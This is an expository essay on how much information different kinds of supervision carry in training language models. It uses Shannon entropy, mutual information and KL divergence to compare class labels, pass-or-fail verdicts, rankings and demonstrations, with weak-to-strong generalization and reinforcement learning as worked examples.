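# How much information supervision carries: a class label compared with a long generated output

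## Labels, long outputs and how information is counted

In machine learning, a supervisor is a person or model whose judgments or examples train another model, the student. A supervisor's judgment can carry very little information. For example, a supervisor may read a few sentences of a film review and mark it positive or negative, or read a mathematical proof of 1,000 tokens and mark it correct or incorrect. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.) Either mark carries at most one bit on average, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying the proof itself among all texts of the same length can take a thousand bits or many thousands, depending on what the reader already expects proofs to look like.

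A student that learns to write proofs from such marks must therefore get most of what it writes from elsewhere. Information theory offers a way to measure how much. AI safety researchers care about this amount because they expect people to supervise models that outperform them at the task, and a short mark on a long output may be the most those people can give.

### The weak-to-strong setup

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to steer language models, reinforces the behaviour that human evaluators rate highly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this works well when the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. As an example where people could not, they describe a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human supervisors could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or whether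 it is safe to run, although both are yes-or-no questions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same worry about code too complicated for people to parse.

If no human can judge the student's work, no human can score an experiment on this problem either. Burns and colleagues avoid this by using a small model in place of the human, on tasks where the researchers have the right answers.

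They first fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, that is, they train it further on one narrow task. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels examples from outside its own training data. (For the language tasks, the researchers split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on the first half and took its predictions on the second.) Next they fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on those predictions, mistakes included. A second copy of the large model trains on the correct labels and shows how well the student could have done with perfect supervision. The score is the share of the gap that the student closes:

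performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the score is 0.5. Any score above zero means that a strong student trained on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels did better than the supervisor, which is called weak-to-strong generalization.

A student can outperform its supervisor even though training rewards it for agreeing with the supervisor. Burns and colleagues reason that a large pretrained model probably has the relevant ability already. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should also represent in some form whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to elicit the ability, which should take less information than teaching it from scratch.

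The original tasks have short answers. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets, such as film-review sentiment, into two-way classification with roughly balanced classes. They added chess puzzles, where the answer is the best next move, and a task of predicting which of two assistant replies a person preferred. On the language tasks the weak labels were "soft", meaning the supervisor gave its probability for each class rather than a yes or no. They left complicated generative tasks to future work. Anthropic's version comes closer to long outputs, because the weak model demonstrates what it considers ideal outputs and the strong model learns from the demonstrations. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) keeps the same motivation but reduces one version of the setup to linear regression, with a teacher that labels fresh inputs for a student.

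A small model is an imperfect stand-in for a human supervisor. Future models will have learned from huge amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what the supervisor would say, including mistakes. The large models in the original experiments had no comparable training in imitating small ones.

### Surprisal, entropy and two ways to compare

This way of counting information goes back to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which treats a message as one selection from a set of possible messages. The information in a message depends on what else the sender might have selected. Selecting one of N equally likely messages takes log₂ N bits, so a teletype with 32 symbols sends five bits per symbol. Because the measure is logarithmic, information adds up: two punched cards hold twice as much as one. The measure ignores what a message means, which Shannon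 calls "irrelevant to the engineering problem", even when the message is a judgment on a proof.

When the possible outcomes are not equally likely, the information in one of them is its **surprisal**:

surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the receiver gave the outcome beforehand. An outcome with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. A certain outcome has none, because the receiver learns nothing from it.

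**Entropy** is the average surprisal over all the possible outcomes:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose that 90% of a batch of film reviews are positive. A "positive" label then has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits and a "negative" one 3.32 bits. The average over the batch, which is the entropy, is 0.47 bits. The entropy of a two-way choice is highest, at exactly one bit, when the two answers are equally likely. Shannon, who credits the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey, introduced it as short for "binary digit", but it also means a unit of information, and the double meaning has caused confusion ever since. *Information Theory* (2018), a tutorial, compares a binary digit to a pint bottle, which may hold anything from nothing to a full pint. Similarly, a yes-or-no label can be stored as one binary digit, but it carries between zero and one bit of information on average.

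**Mutual information** is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing, X, from learning another, Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The last term is the entropy that X still has, on average, once Y is known. If half the reviews in a batch are positive and half are negative, the true sentiment of a review has 1 bit of entropy before the label arrives. If the supervisor is right three times out of four on both kinds of review, 0.81 bits remain afterwards, so the label carries 0.19 bits about the truth. A supervisor who tosses a coin also produces labels with 1 bit of entropy, since entropy measures how unpredictable the labels are. But those labels have zero mutual information with the truth, because they are unrelated to the right answer.

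**Kullback–Leibler divergence** compares two sets of probabilities for the same outcomes. If outcomes really occur with probabilities P, and a receiver expects probabilities Q, the divergence is the average extra surprisal that the receiver suffers for having the wrong expectations:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂ (P / Q)

When 90% of reviews are positive and the receiver expects an even split, the divergence is 0.53 bits per review. Adding the entropy of 0.47 bits, which remains even with perfect expectations, gives the 1 bit per review that this receiver experiences. The divergence is asymmetric, so if the reviews split evenly and the receiver expects 90% positive, it is 0.74 bits instead. It is zero only when the expectations match the actual proportions. In training, the same formula can measure how far a student's probabilities have moved from their starting values.

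### From tokens to whole outputs

A language model works through a text one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The probability of the whole text is the product of these, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) writes it out:

P(text) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

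Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisal of the text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 make a text with probability 1/16, and their surprisals of 1, 2 and 1 bits add up to 4 bits.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, uses this sum as the approximate length of a file that a second copy of the model could turn back into the original text. The technique is arithmetic coding. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The sender keeps the piece for the actual first token, divides that piece in the same way for the second token, and so on. The three tokens above leave an interval of width 1/16, and about four binary digits are enough to identify it. The receiver, who has the same model,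 can make the same divisions and read off the tokens. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) gives minus the logarithm of a text's probability as the optimal code length, and arithmetic coding comes within a bit or two of it. An output's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down this way for a receiver who already has a given model, and a better model makes it shorter.

A reader who knows nothing about language or mathematics has to treat every token in the 1,000-token proof as equally likely at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token then carries log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.61 bits, and the whole proof about 16,610 bits. If the reader instead has a language model with an average surprisal of 1 bit per token on this text, as if it gave each token in turn a probability of one half, the same proof carries 1,000 bits. The difference of 15,610 bits is due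 to the model's prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to outputs before it receives any supervision on the task.

Shannon estimated the redundancy of ordinary English at roughly 50%, counting only patterns that span up to about eight letters, which means that the structure of the language determines about half of what people write. He also showed that, for long sequences, one can usually act as if there were only 2^(HN) of them, where N is the number of symbols and H is the entropy per symbol. At 1 bit per token, there are about 2^1000, or 10^301, reasonably probable texts of 1,000 tokens, compared with 10^5000 possible texts for a reader who knows nothing about the language.

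One bit per token is a round figure for the average, and the information is spread very unevenly across tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examines the reasoning that language models write out before an answer and finds that most tokens have low entropy. The preceding text almost determines word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. A minority of "forking" tokens, where the reasoning could go several ways, have high entropy. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) finds that the least uncertain 60% of tokens contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. If the example proof followed that pattern, about 600 of its tokens would carry almost no information and the other 400 would carry about 2.5 bits each.

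Both papers, though, measure models on text the models generated themselves, and a correct proof may not resemble such text. If the proof depends on an idea that is unlikely under the model, the token that introduces the idea might have a probability of one in a million and carry about 20 bits by itself. For a proof well beyond the student's ability, an estimate of 1 bit per token could be much too low.

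### Three quantities to keep apart

It is tempting to compare the 1 bit in a label with the 1,000 bits in a proof and conclude that the supervisor has fallen 999 bits short. That would be too quick, because a student does not have to reproduce one particular text. It has to produce something good enough, and the supervisor has to be able to recognise it. There are three separate things to measure here:

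- the bits that the label transmits;
- the bits needed to land in the acceptable set, which contains every output to the prompt that meets the standard, however it is worded;
- what the supervisor must know or compute to give the right label.

Suppose the supervisor draws each proof from a pile in which half the proofs are sound and half contain a planted error. If the supervisor always labels correctly, each label carries exactly 1 bit of information about whether the proof is sound. The proofs come from a source other than the student because a weak student's attempts might nearly all fail, and labels on them would then carry little information.

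The second quantity depends on the pass rate, the probability that an output sampled from the student falls in the acceptable set:

bits needed = −log₂ (pass rate)

Suppose there are 2^600 acceptable proofs, counting every variation in wording, notation and order, and the student gives each the same probability, 2^−1000. Their total probability is then 2^−400, so narrowing the student's output to this set takes 400 bits. That is less than the 1,000 bits needed to specify one exact text, but still far more than 1. For the reader who knows nothing, narrowing the output to the same set takes 16,010 bits. The number of bits depends on both the student and the task, and a student with a better prior needs fewer, while the label's size stays the same.

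A planted error in a proof may be a single symbol, such as a "≤" where the argument needs "<". To label proofs reliably, the supervisor has to follow each step the conclusion depends on and know the definitions and theorems the proof uses. A supervisor who skims, misses the errors and judges by how polished the proof looks will still give one label per proof. If polish is unrelated to soundness, those labels carry no information about soundness, yet they look the same as a careful supervisor's labels. A film review also gets one label, but an ordinary reader can supply it in seconds.

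Bits are a poor unit for this third quantity. A proof's text and the rules of logic determine whether it is valid, so someone with unlimited time to reason could work out the label and would learn nothing from being told it. Shannon's measure does not count the work of reasoning, which for a long proof is most of what a supervisor contributes.

The second quantity can also be large when the third is small, and the reverse. A student that has to guess a 400-bit password needs 400 bits because the acceptable set has only one member, but anyone who has the password can easily check a guess. The reverse is true of Burns and colleagues' example of a million lines of code. If the prompt is "Is this program safe to run?", the student only has to answer yes or no, so even a student with no idea needs only 1 bit to reach the right answer. The label that marks the answer right or wrong transmits at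 most 1 bit on average, but the supervisor has to understand the program to give that label correctly.

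## How many bits a label, a demonstration and a verdict carry

Besides giving yes-or-no labels, a supervisor can pick the better of two outputs, score an output out of ten, or write a demonstration, which is a complete example output for the student to imitate. A signal chosen from N options carries at most log₂ N bits on average, and it carries that much only when the student finds every option equally likely. A demonstration has no fixed maximum. It carries its surprisal under the student, which depends on how long the output is and how unexpected the student finds it.

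| Signal | Ceiling in bits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label among k classes | log₂ k | 2 bits for four classes |
| Verdict (pass or fail on the student's own output) | 1 | 1 bit at a pass rate of 50% |
| Preference between two outputs | 1 | 1 bit if either is equally likely to win |
| Ranking of n outputs, without ties | log₂ n! | 4.58 bits for four outputs |
| Score on a scale with s points | log₂ s | 3.32 bits for a score from 1 to 10 |
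| Demonstration | None fixed | 1,000 bits for the example proof, at 1 bit per token |

A ranking of four outputs settles six pairwise comparisons but carries at most 4.58 bits, because some comparisons follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Longer rankings still carry more bits for each output the supervisor reads. Ranking eight outputs can carry 15.3 bits, or 1.9 per output, compared with 0.5 per output for a preference between two.

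A score often carries much less information than it could. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) train language models on open-ended writing tasks, with another model as the judge. They point out that many good responses get the same top score, so the model being trained can't tell which of them the judge prefers. If a judge gives 90% of responses a 10 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine scores, the score carries only 0.79 bits on average, less than a fair coin toss.

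A finer scale does not necessarily provide more information. A reward stored in 16 binary digits can carry at most 16 bits, but the judge may not be able to make distinctions that fine. Ye and colleagues also put the ceiling for 1,024 tokens of written criticism at about 17,600 bits, but warn that the usable information may be much smaller.

### What a verdict is worth

If a fraction p of the student's outputs pass, a verdict carries this much on average:

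H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This assumes that the supervisor judges correctly, since mistakes lower the figure, and that the student cannot predict which of its outputs will pass.

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average bits per verdict | Verdicts needed for 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.152 | 0.469 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 0.081 | 12 |
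| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, a pass carries almost 10 bits, but the student needs 1,000 attempts on average to get one. About nine in ten batches of 100 attempts contain no pass. Training is very noisy because the information comes rarely and in large amounts. For the example proof, where acceptable outputs had a total probability of 2^−400, the student would never see a pass in practice.

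Lecture slides from the University of Liège illustrate this with two guessing games. In "sixty-three", the player identifies a whole number from 0 to 63 by asking yes-or-no questions. A good player first asks whether the number is 32 or more, then keeps halving the range, and finds the number after six questions that each provide 1 bit. In "submarine", which the slides credit to David MacKay's 2003 textbook, the player searches for a submarine on an eight-by-eight grid by firing at one square at a time.

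Both games have 64 possibilities and yes-or-no answers, but the first shot at the submarine has only a 1 in 64 chance of hitting. A miss on that shot therefore carries only 0.02 bits, and the shot's result carries 0.12 bits on average. Finding the submarine takes 32.5 shots on average. Similarly, a student that learns from verdicts on its own outputs can find out only whether the particular output it tried is acceptable.

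A supervisor can judge several outputs for the same prompt. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, count k pass-or-fail verdicts as k × H(p) bits, so at most k. Eight verdicts at a pass rate p of 10% give 3.75 bits. The eight outputs may contain thousands of tokens, but the student generated them itself, and without the verdicts they contain no signal about how to improve.

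The trainer can partly control the pass rate by replacing easy problems with harder ones as the student improves or, in a game, by having the student play an opponent nearly as strong as itself. Both methods keep the pass rate closer to 50%, where each verdict carries the most information.

### Demonstrations compared with verdicts

The example proof carries 1,000 bits as a demonstration. Of these, 400 narrow the possibilities to the acceptable proofs. The other 600 pick one of the 2^600 acceptable proofs, so they determine things like wording, notation and the order of the steps.

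A student that learns by imitation cannot tell which bits matter, so Morris and colleagues argue that it has to treat every token as equally informative and store irrelevant details along with the useful structure. When a student learns from verdicts, the features of an output that matter correlate with passing, and the rest average out over many samples. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis about why learning from verdicts might need smaller changes to a model. The 600 bits can still be useful, since a student may also need to learn a house style or a standard notation.

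Counting supervised tokens can also greatly overstate how much separate information they carry. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model trains on its own outputs, and a teacher model gives feedback at every token. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that feedback at two different positions may change the student's parameters in nearly the same way, and that some of the changes may reflect quirks of a single output.

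Comparing the surprisal of a shown answer with the average information in a verdict can easily give the false impression that verdicts become the richer signal once the student is usually right. If a question has only one correct answer, a single token to which the student gives probability p, the answer's surprisal is −log₂ p bits, while a verdict on the student's guess carries H(p) bits on average. For an untrained student with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, these are 16.6 bits and 0.0002 bits. At p = 0.5 both are 1 bit, and at p = 0.9 they are 0.15 and 0.47 bits.

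This comparison is wrong because the first number is the surprisal of one outcome and the second is an average over outcomes, when both should be averages. At p = 0.9, there is a 10% chance that the correct answer is something else, and seeing that answer would provide a lot of information.

Suppose the student gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these match how often each is correct. Being shown the correct answer then carries, on average:

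0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits

For the verdict, the student first samples a guess from the same probabilities. A guess of the first answer has a 50% chance of passing, a guess of the second 30%, and a guess of the third 20%, so verdicts on them carry 1, 0.88 and 0.72 bits. The average is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.72 ≈ 0.91 bits

If the student always guessed its favourite answer, the verdict would carry 1 bit, which is still less than 1.49.

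The verdict never carries more information than the label here, because anyone who knows the correct answer and the student's guess can work out the verdict. After a correct guess, both carry the same amount. After a wrong guess, the verdict rules out only the guessed answer, while the label rules out every answer but the correct one. For example, if the student guesses the first answer and the third is correct, the verdict carries 1 bit and the label 2.32. With only two possible answers, the two always carry the same amount, because a fail on one answer identifies the other as correct.

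This argument assumes that there is one correct answer. A proof or a program usually has many acceptable versions, and seeing one does not reveal whether a different one is also acceptable. If the supervisor always demonstrates the standard textbook proof and the student already knows it, the demonstration carries almost no information. But if the student has found another proof and is unsure whether it works, a verdict on that proof could carry a full bit. A demonstration of a long output usually carries many more bits than a verdict, but it may not include the one the student needs.

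### Bits per token of training

Verdicts on long outputs also take more computation, because the student has to generate the whole output before it gets one. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the size of this effect in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford Martin AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford. He compares pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, with later reinforcement learning on tasks that a machine can check.

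Each token in pretraining is in effect a very short demonstration. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so an untrained model can gain roughly that much from each token. Once the model knows how common each token is, it can gain about 11 bits. For most of training, the model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates the remaining information at about 3 bits.

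As a rough check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's parameters (about 3 × 10^13 binary digits) by the number of training tokens (about 10^13) and again gets about 3 bits per token. I would give this check little weight, since a parameter stored in 32 binary digits may hold fewer than 32 bits of information.

In reinforcement learning, one verdict may cover thousands of tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. A verdict carries at most 1 bit, so outputs of that length receive less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an agent's attempt at a task such as software engineering that takes a person an hour or two uses about a million output tokens, which would mean less than 1 bit per million.

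| Stage of training | Estimated ceiling per token |
|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | about 16 bits |
| Most of pretraining | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long reasoning | under 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks | under 0.000001 bits |

These are estimates from October 2025, and the last two figures would be lower for longer tasks. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit per attempt, and it carries that much only when the pass rate is 50%. Verdicts at a 99% pass rate carry no more information than verdicts at 1%, which Ord notes could be a problem for anyone who wants to make a model more reliable at a task it already does well.

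He cautions that these numbers are ceilings. The student may receive less information and may not make good use of what it receives, so a method with a higher ceiling could still teach less. Scoring partial success could raise the ceiling in reinforcement learning, although he doubts that a student could extract more than a few useful bits from a score.

Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty discussion-board comment is of very little use, however many bits it takes to record. The ratio between the rows of the table is therefore a poor guide to how much ability each stage adds, but better evidence of how much new detail a model can take in.

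Ord still thinks that a gap this large probably matters. His best guess is that reinforcement learning has worked so well anyway because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, and that it will lead to less improvement on tasks outside the training. Another possible explanation is that a few bits are enough when the model already has most of the ability and only needs to learn which part of it to use.

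### Can one label remove many bits of uncertainty?

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) develop this second explanation in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They argue that a yes-or-no label can provide more than 1 bit, because it may reveal which rule governs the data. In their "hypothesis collapse" model, a student considers m equally likely rules, then sees one labelled example that fits only one of them. The student's uncertainty about the rule falls from log₂ m bits to zero, which is a gain of 3 bits in their example with eight rules.

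To check the claim, it helps to have a definition of how much a label reveals about a rule. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, study a student that starts with probabilities over a set of possible rules, receives correct labels one at a time, and drops every rule that disagrees with a label. The information in a label is minus the logarithm of the share of probability that survives:

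information = −log₂ (probability of the rules left after the label / probability of the rules left before it)

A single yes-or-no label can remove many bits of uncertainty. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules. If half of them predict the label, it leaves 512 rules and carries 1 bit. But if just one rule predicts "yes" for an input and the label is "yes", only that rule remains and the label carries 10 bits.

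It will rarely do so, though. If the student's probabilities are right, "yes" arrives once in 1,024 times. The rest of the time the label is "no", which removes one rule and carries 0.0014 bits. The average is:

(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

This is the submarine game again, with rules in place of squares. The average information a label gives about the rule is the mutual information between the two. It equals the label's entropy minus the entropy the label still has once the rule is known, so it cannot exceed the label's entropy.

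This mutual information cannot be as large as log₂ m when the label has little entropy, although Donoway and colleagues write that it can. The surprisal of one lucky label can be that large, but mutual information is an average over all possible labels.

The formal version of their claim does not get around this limit either. It makes two assumptions about the example:

- exactly one rule predicts the label that the student sees;
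- every possible label has the same number of rules predicting it.

Together these mean that exactly one rule predicts each label, so there must be as many labels as rules. With a yes-or-no label there can only be two rules, and the student gains 1 bit. To gain 3 bits about eight rules, the student needs a label with eight possible values, whose ceiling is 3 bits anyway. The paper's appendix partly accounts for this by limiting how much one label adds to excess description length, the paper's measure of how much generalizable information a model absorbs in training. The limit is the smaller of the label's ceiling and log₂ m.

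One example can also carry many bits through the choice of input, and it is easy to credit these to the label by mistake. Suppose there are 1,024 inputs and 1,024 possible rules, and under each rule the answer is "yes" for a single, different input. A supervisor who knows the rule could show the student that input. If the student knows that the supervisor chooses examples this way, it learns the rule from that one example and gains 10 bits. All 10 come from the choice of input, because the student already knew the label would be "yes". Haussler and colleagues avoid this complication by fixing the sequence of inputs in advance.

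In Donoway and colleagues' example of a pretrained student, the supervision is a written answer instead of a yes-or-no label. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a student might reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on what it thinks the task is. One example answer can show the student which task is meant. If the three replies are equally likely, that answer carries 1.58 bits, which is all the student needs. One answer is enough because the student had so few possibilities left to choose between, not because the answer carried more information than its entropy.

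### Why one bit can improve every later prediction

Learning about a rule is useful because a student can apply what it learns repeatedly. Imagine a student that can tell perfectly whether a film review is positive, but has to answer with 0 or 1 and doesn't know which number means "positive". It has a 50% chance of getting any given review right. From one correct label, it learns which number is which. This reduces its average number of mistakes on 1,000 further reviews from 500 to zero.

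Each of those 1,000 answers had 1 bit of uncertainty when considered separately, but they all depended on the same unknown bit. A student that received the correct label after each review would be unsure about the first label and certain about the rest, so the 1,000 labels together would give it only 1 bit of new information.

By contrast, if a supervisor labels 1,000 reviews by tossing a coin, the labels contain 1,000 bits, but none of them helps with the next review. Donoway and colleagues prove more generally that random labels don't help a student predict new ones, so their measure is zero on average for such labels.

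There is also a precise link between information and mistakes. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, consider a student that predicts each yes-or-no label before receiving it. They prove that, on average,

chance of a wrong prediction ≤ ½ × information in the label

This holds for the best possible predictor and for a student that picks one of the remaining rules at random and follows it. When half the remaining rules predict "yes", the label carries 1 bit and the student is wrong half the time, so the two sides are equal. When all the remaining rules agree, the label carries no information and the student makes no mistake.

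Because the information from each label adds up, the result also limits the total number of mistakes. The labels cannot provide more information about the rule than the student lacked at the start. With 1,024 equally likely rules, the student lacks 10 bits, so it makes at most 5 mistakes on average, however many cases it sees. If it guessed by tossing a coin, it would make about half a million mistakes on a million cases.

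Ten labels are enough to identify the rule only if each one splits the remaining rules in half. If nearly all the remaining rules predict most of the labels, identifying the exact rule can take far longer. The student makes few mistakes in the meantime, because the remaining rules mostly give the same answers.

A better prior lowers the limit further. If the student's initial probabilities favour a few of the rules and have an entropy of 2 bits, it makes at most one mistake on average, provided those probabilities are accurate. This may be the best reason to expect a strong pretrained model to learn a task from a few labels, because it may start out favouring a few sensible ways to do the task.

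If the student's prior differs from the way the true rule is chosen, however, Haussler and colleagues have to add a penalty to the limit, based on the distance between the two. A student that considers the true rule very unlikely may make many mistakes before it stops favouring other rules. If it gives the true rule zero probability, labels can eliminate the alternatives but cannot add the true rule to those it considers.

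## How verdicts select among outputs the student can already write

A verdict can make an output more or less likely in future, but the student has to write that output before a supervisor can judge it. The student therefore provides some of the bits in an acceptable output, and selection has to provide the rest.

### Dividing the bits

Suppose the student gives each possible output y the probability P(y), and its pass rate is p. Now throw away every output that fails. The acceptable outputs keep their proportions to one another, but their total probability rises from p to 1, so each one becomes 1/p times as likely:

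Q(y) = P(y) / p

Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of Q/P. That ratio is 1/p for every acceptable output, so the average is simply

D(Q‖P) = log₂ (1/p)

For a student that passes once in 1,024 attempts, the smallest move that makes it pass every time is 10 bits. Any distribution R that always passes diverges from the student's distribution P by log₂ (1/p), where p is the student's pass rate, plus R's divergence from Q, which is P conditioned on passing. That second divergence is never negative.

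The definition of Q also splits the surprisal of each acceptable output:

−log₂ P(y) = log₂ (1/p) + (−log₂ Q(y))

The term log₂ (1/p) is the surprisal of the student producing any acceptable output, so it is the same for every acceptable output. The other term is the output's surprisal among acceptable outputs, which depends only on the relative probabilities the student assigns to them.

A student that passes most of the time needs a slightly smaller move. Going from a pass rate of p to a pass rate of q takes at least

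q log₂ (q / p) + (1 − q) log₂ ((1 − q) / (1 − p))

bits, which comes to 8.5 bits for a rise from 1 in 1,024 to 90%.

At 400 bits, the earlier example proof is out of reach of selection, so take an easier theorem, with 2^1,000 acceptable proofs of 1,000 tokens, and a student that proves it once in 1,024 attempts. Suppose a typical acceptable proof still has a surprisal of 1,000 bits under this student. The bits then divide as follows:

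| | Landing among acceptable proofs | Picking one of them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer who knows nothing | 15,610 | 1,000 | 16,610 |
| Student | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Saved by the student's prior | 15,600 | 10 | 15,610 |

It takes 15,610 bits to get from random tokens to an acceptable proof. The student's prior supplies 15,600 of them, and the verdicts supply the other 10, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the total.

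Most of the remaining 990 bits, like the 600 bits in the earlier example, are free choices of wording, notation and approach rather than further knowledge. The verdict doesn't depend on these choices, so selection doesn't change how the student makes them. If 99% of the student's acceptable proofs use induction, 99% still will after ideal selection, even if the supervisor would have preferred a direct argument. This may not matter much for a proof, but in a program the free choices include how easily a person can read and maintain the code.

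Real training only approximates Q. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) finds that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends towards the solutions closest to the original model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, while training on demonstrations can end up arbitrarily far away. But training on verdicts can also exaggerate the student's existing preferences, because it reinforces the approaches the student samples most. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) traces most of this narrowing to the opening of a solution, before the first arithmetic operation. The trained model had mostly stopped starting rarely used approaches but could still carry them out. When Zhou and Li supplied the opening of such an approach, the model's completion rate for these approaches rose from 1.8% to 21.2%.

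### What selection costs

The simplest selection method is to sample until an output passes, which takes 1/p attempts on average. The outputs that pass follow Q exactly. For p = 2^−10, the search takes an average of 1,024 attempts, and its verdicts carry an average of 11.4 bits in total, which is enough for the 10-bit move.

Another common method, best-of-n sampling, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It can move the distribution by at most

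log n − (n − 1)/n nats

A nat measures information as a bit does, but with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits. To derive the limit, rank all possible outputs by score and let u be the share of the student's probability that lies below a given output. A single sample is equally likely to land at any u between 0 and 1. The best of n samples lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), since the other n − 1 samples must all fall below it. The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under this density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If several outputs share a score or a single output has a large probability, the actual divergence is smaller, so the formula is an upper limit.

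Sixteen samples can therefore provide at most 2.6 bits, and 1,024 samples at most 8.6. For large n, each extra bit requires twice as many samples. Pass-or-fail verdicts provide less than the limit because they don't rank the passing outputs or the failing ones. If each sample passes with probability p = 2^−10 and n = 1,024, the chance of at least one pass is 63%, and selection shifts the output distribution by only 5.4 bits. Raising that chance to 99% takes about 4,700 samples.

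At p = 2^−40, the student would need 1.1 trillion attempts on average to pass once. For proofs of 1,000 tokens, that is about 10^15 tokens, a hundred times the estimated size of GPT-4's training data. With a more realistic million attempts, the student would have less than a one in a million chance of passing even once.

The picture changes completely if the supervisor can split the 40 bits into stages. Suppose the supervisor judges the proof a quarter at a time, and the student finds an acceptable next quarter once in 1,024 attempts. The student keeps each quarter that passes and continues from there, so the attempts add up instead of multiplying:

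| Stages | Bits per stage | Attempts on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.1 trillion |
| 2 | 20 | 2.1 million |
| 4 | 10 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 5 | 256 |

The student still needs 40 bits of selection, but it can now get them in a practical number of attempts. A series of increasingly difficult tasks can have the same effect. If training on passes at each task raises the pass rate on the next to 2^−10, the student can work its way up to a task that it would originally have passed once in a trillion attempts.

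Checking a proof a quarter at a time requires the supervisor to recognise partial work that the student has a reasonable chance of completing. Recognising such work may be harder than checking a finished proof. Graded tasks help only if what the student learns on one task carries over to the next, which the arithmetic does not guarantee.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows that reinforcement learning can fail without stages. Qu trained three small language models on synthetic tasks that combine several simple skills. Some models performed every skill reliably but never sampled a complete solution, and reinforcement learning failed to improve them. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the skills, complete solutions began to appear, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) proposes another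 way to start the search, in which a different model supplies some of the bits needed to find a solution by writing the first few steps, and the student finishes.

### How much of the text changes

Most experiments on learning from verdicts use mathematics problems with a known final answer. The student writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks their final answers. Training then makes the tokens of passing solutions more likely and those of failing solutions less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. If every solution in a group fails, every reward equals the average and the group provides no signal. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 1 in 1,024, this happens 99.2% of the time.

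If verdicts mainly select among things the student already does, a trained model should write much like the base model it started from. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, checked this for four pairs of models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They had the base model write solutions and compared the two models' top-ranked tokens at every position. These differed at only about 1–4% of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's top token was nearly always among the base model's top five, and on average ranked about second. Most of the differences occurred where the base model was already very uncertain.

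Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's at every disagreement reproduced the trained model's score exactly. This was guaranteed because both models always chose their most probable token in this test, so correcting every disagreement produces the trained model's output. Akgül and colleagues treat the match as evidence that these few tokens cause the whole improvement, but the informative result is how few corrections were needed.

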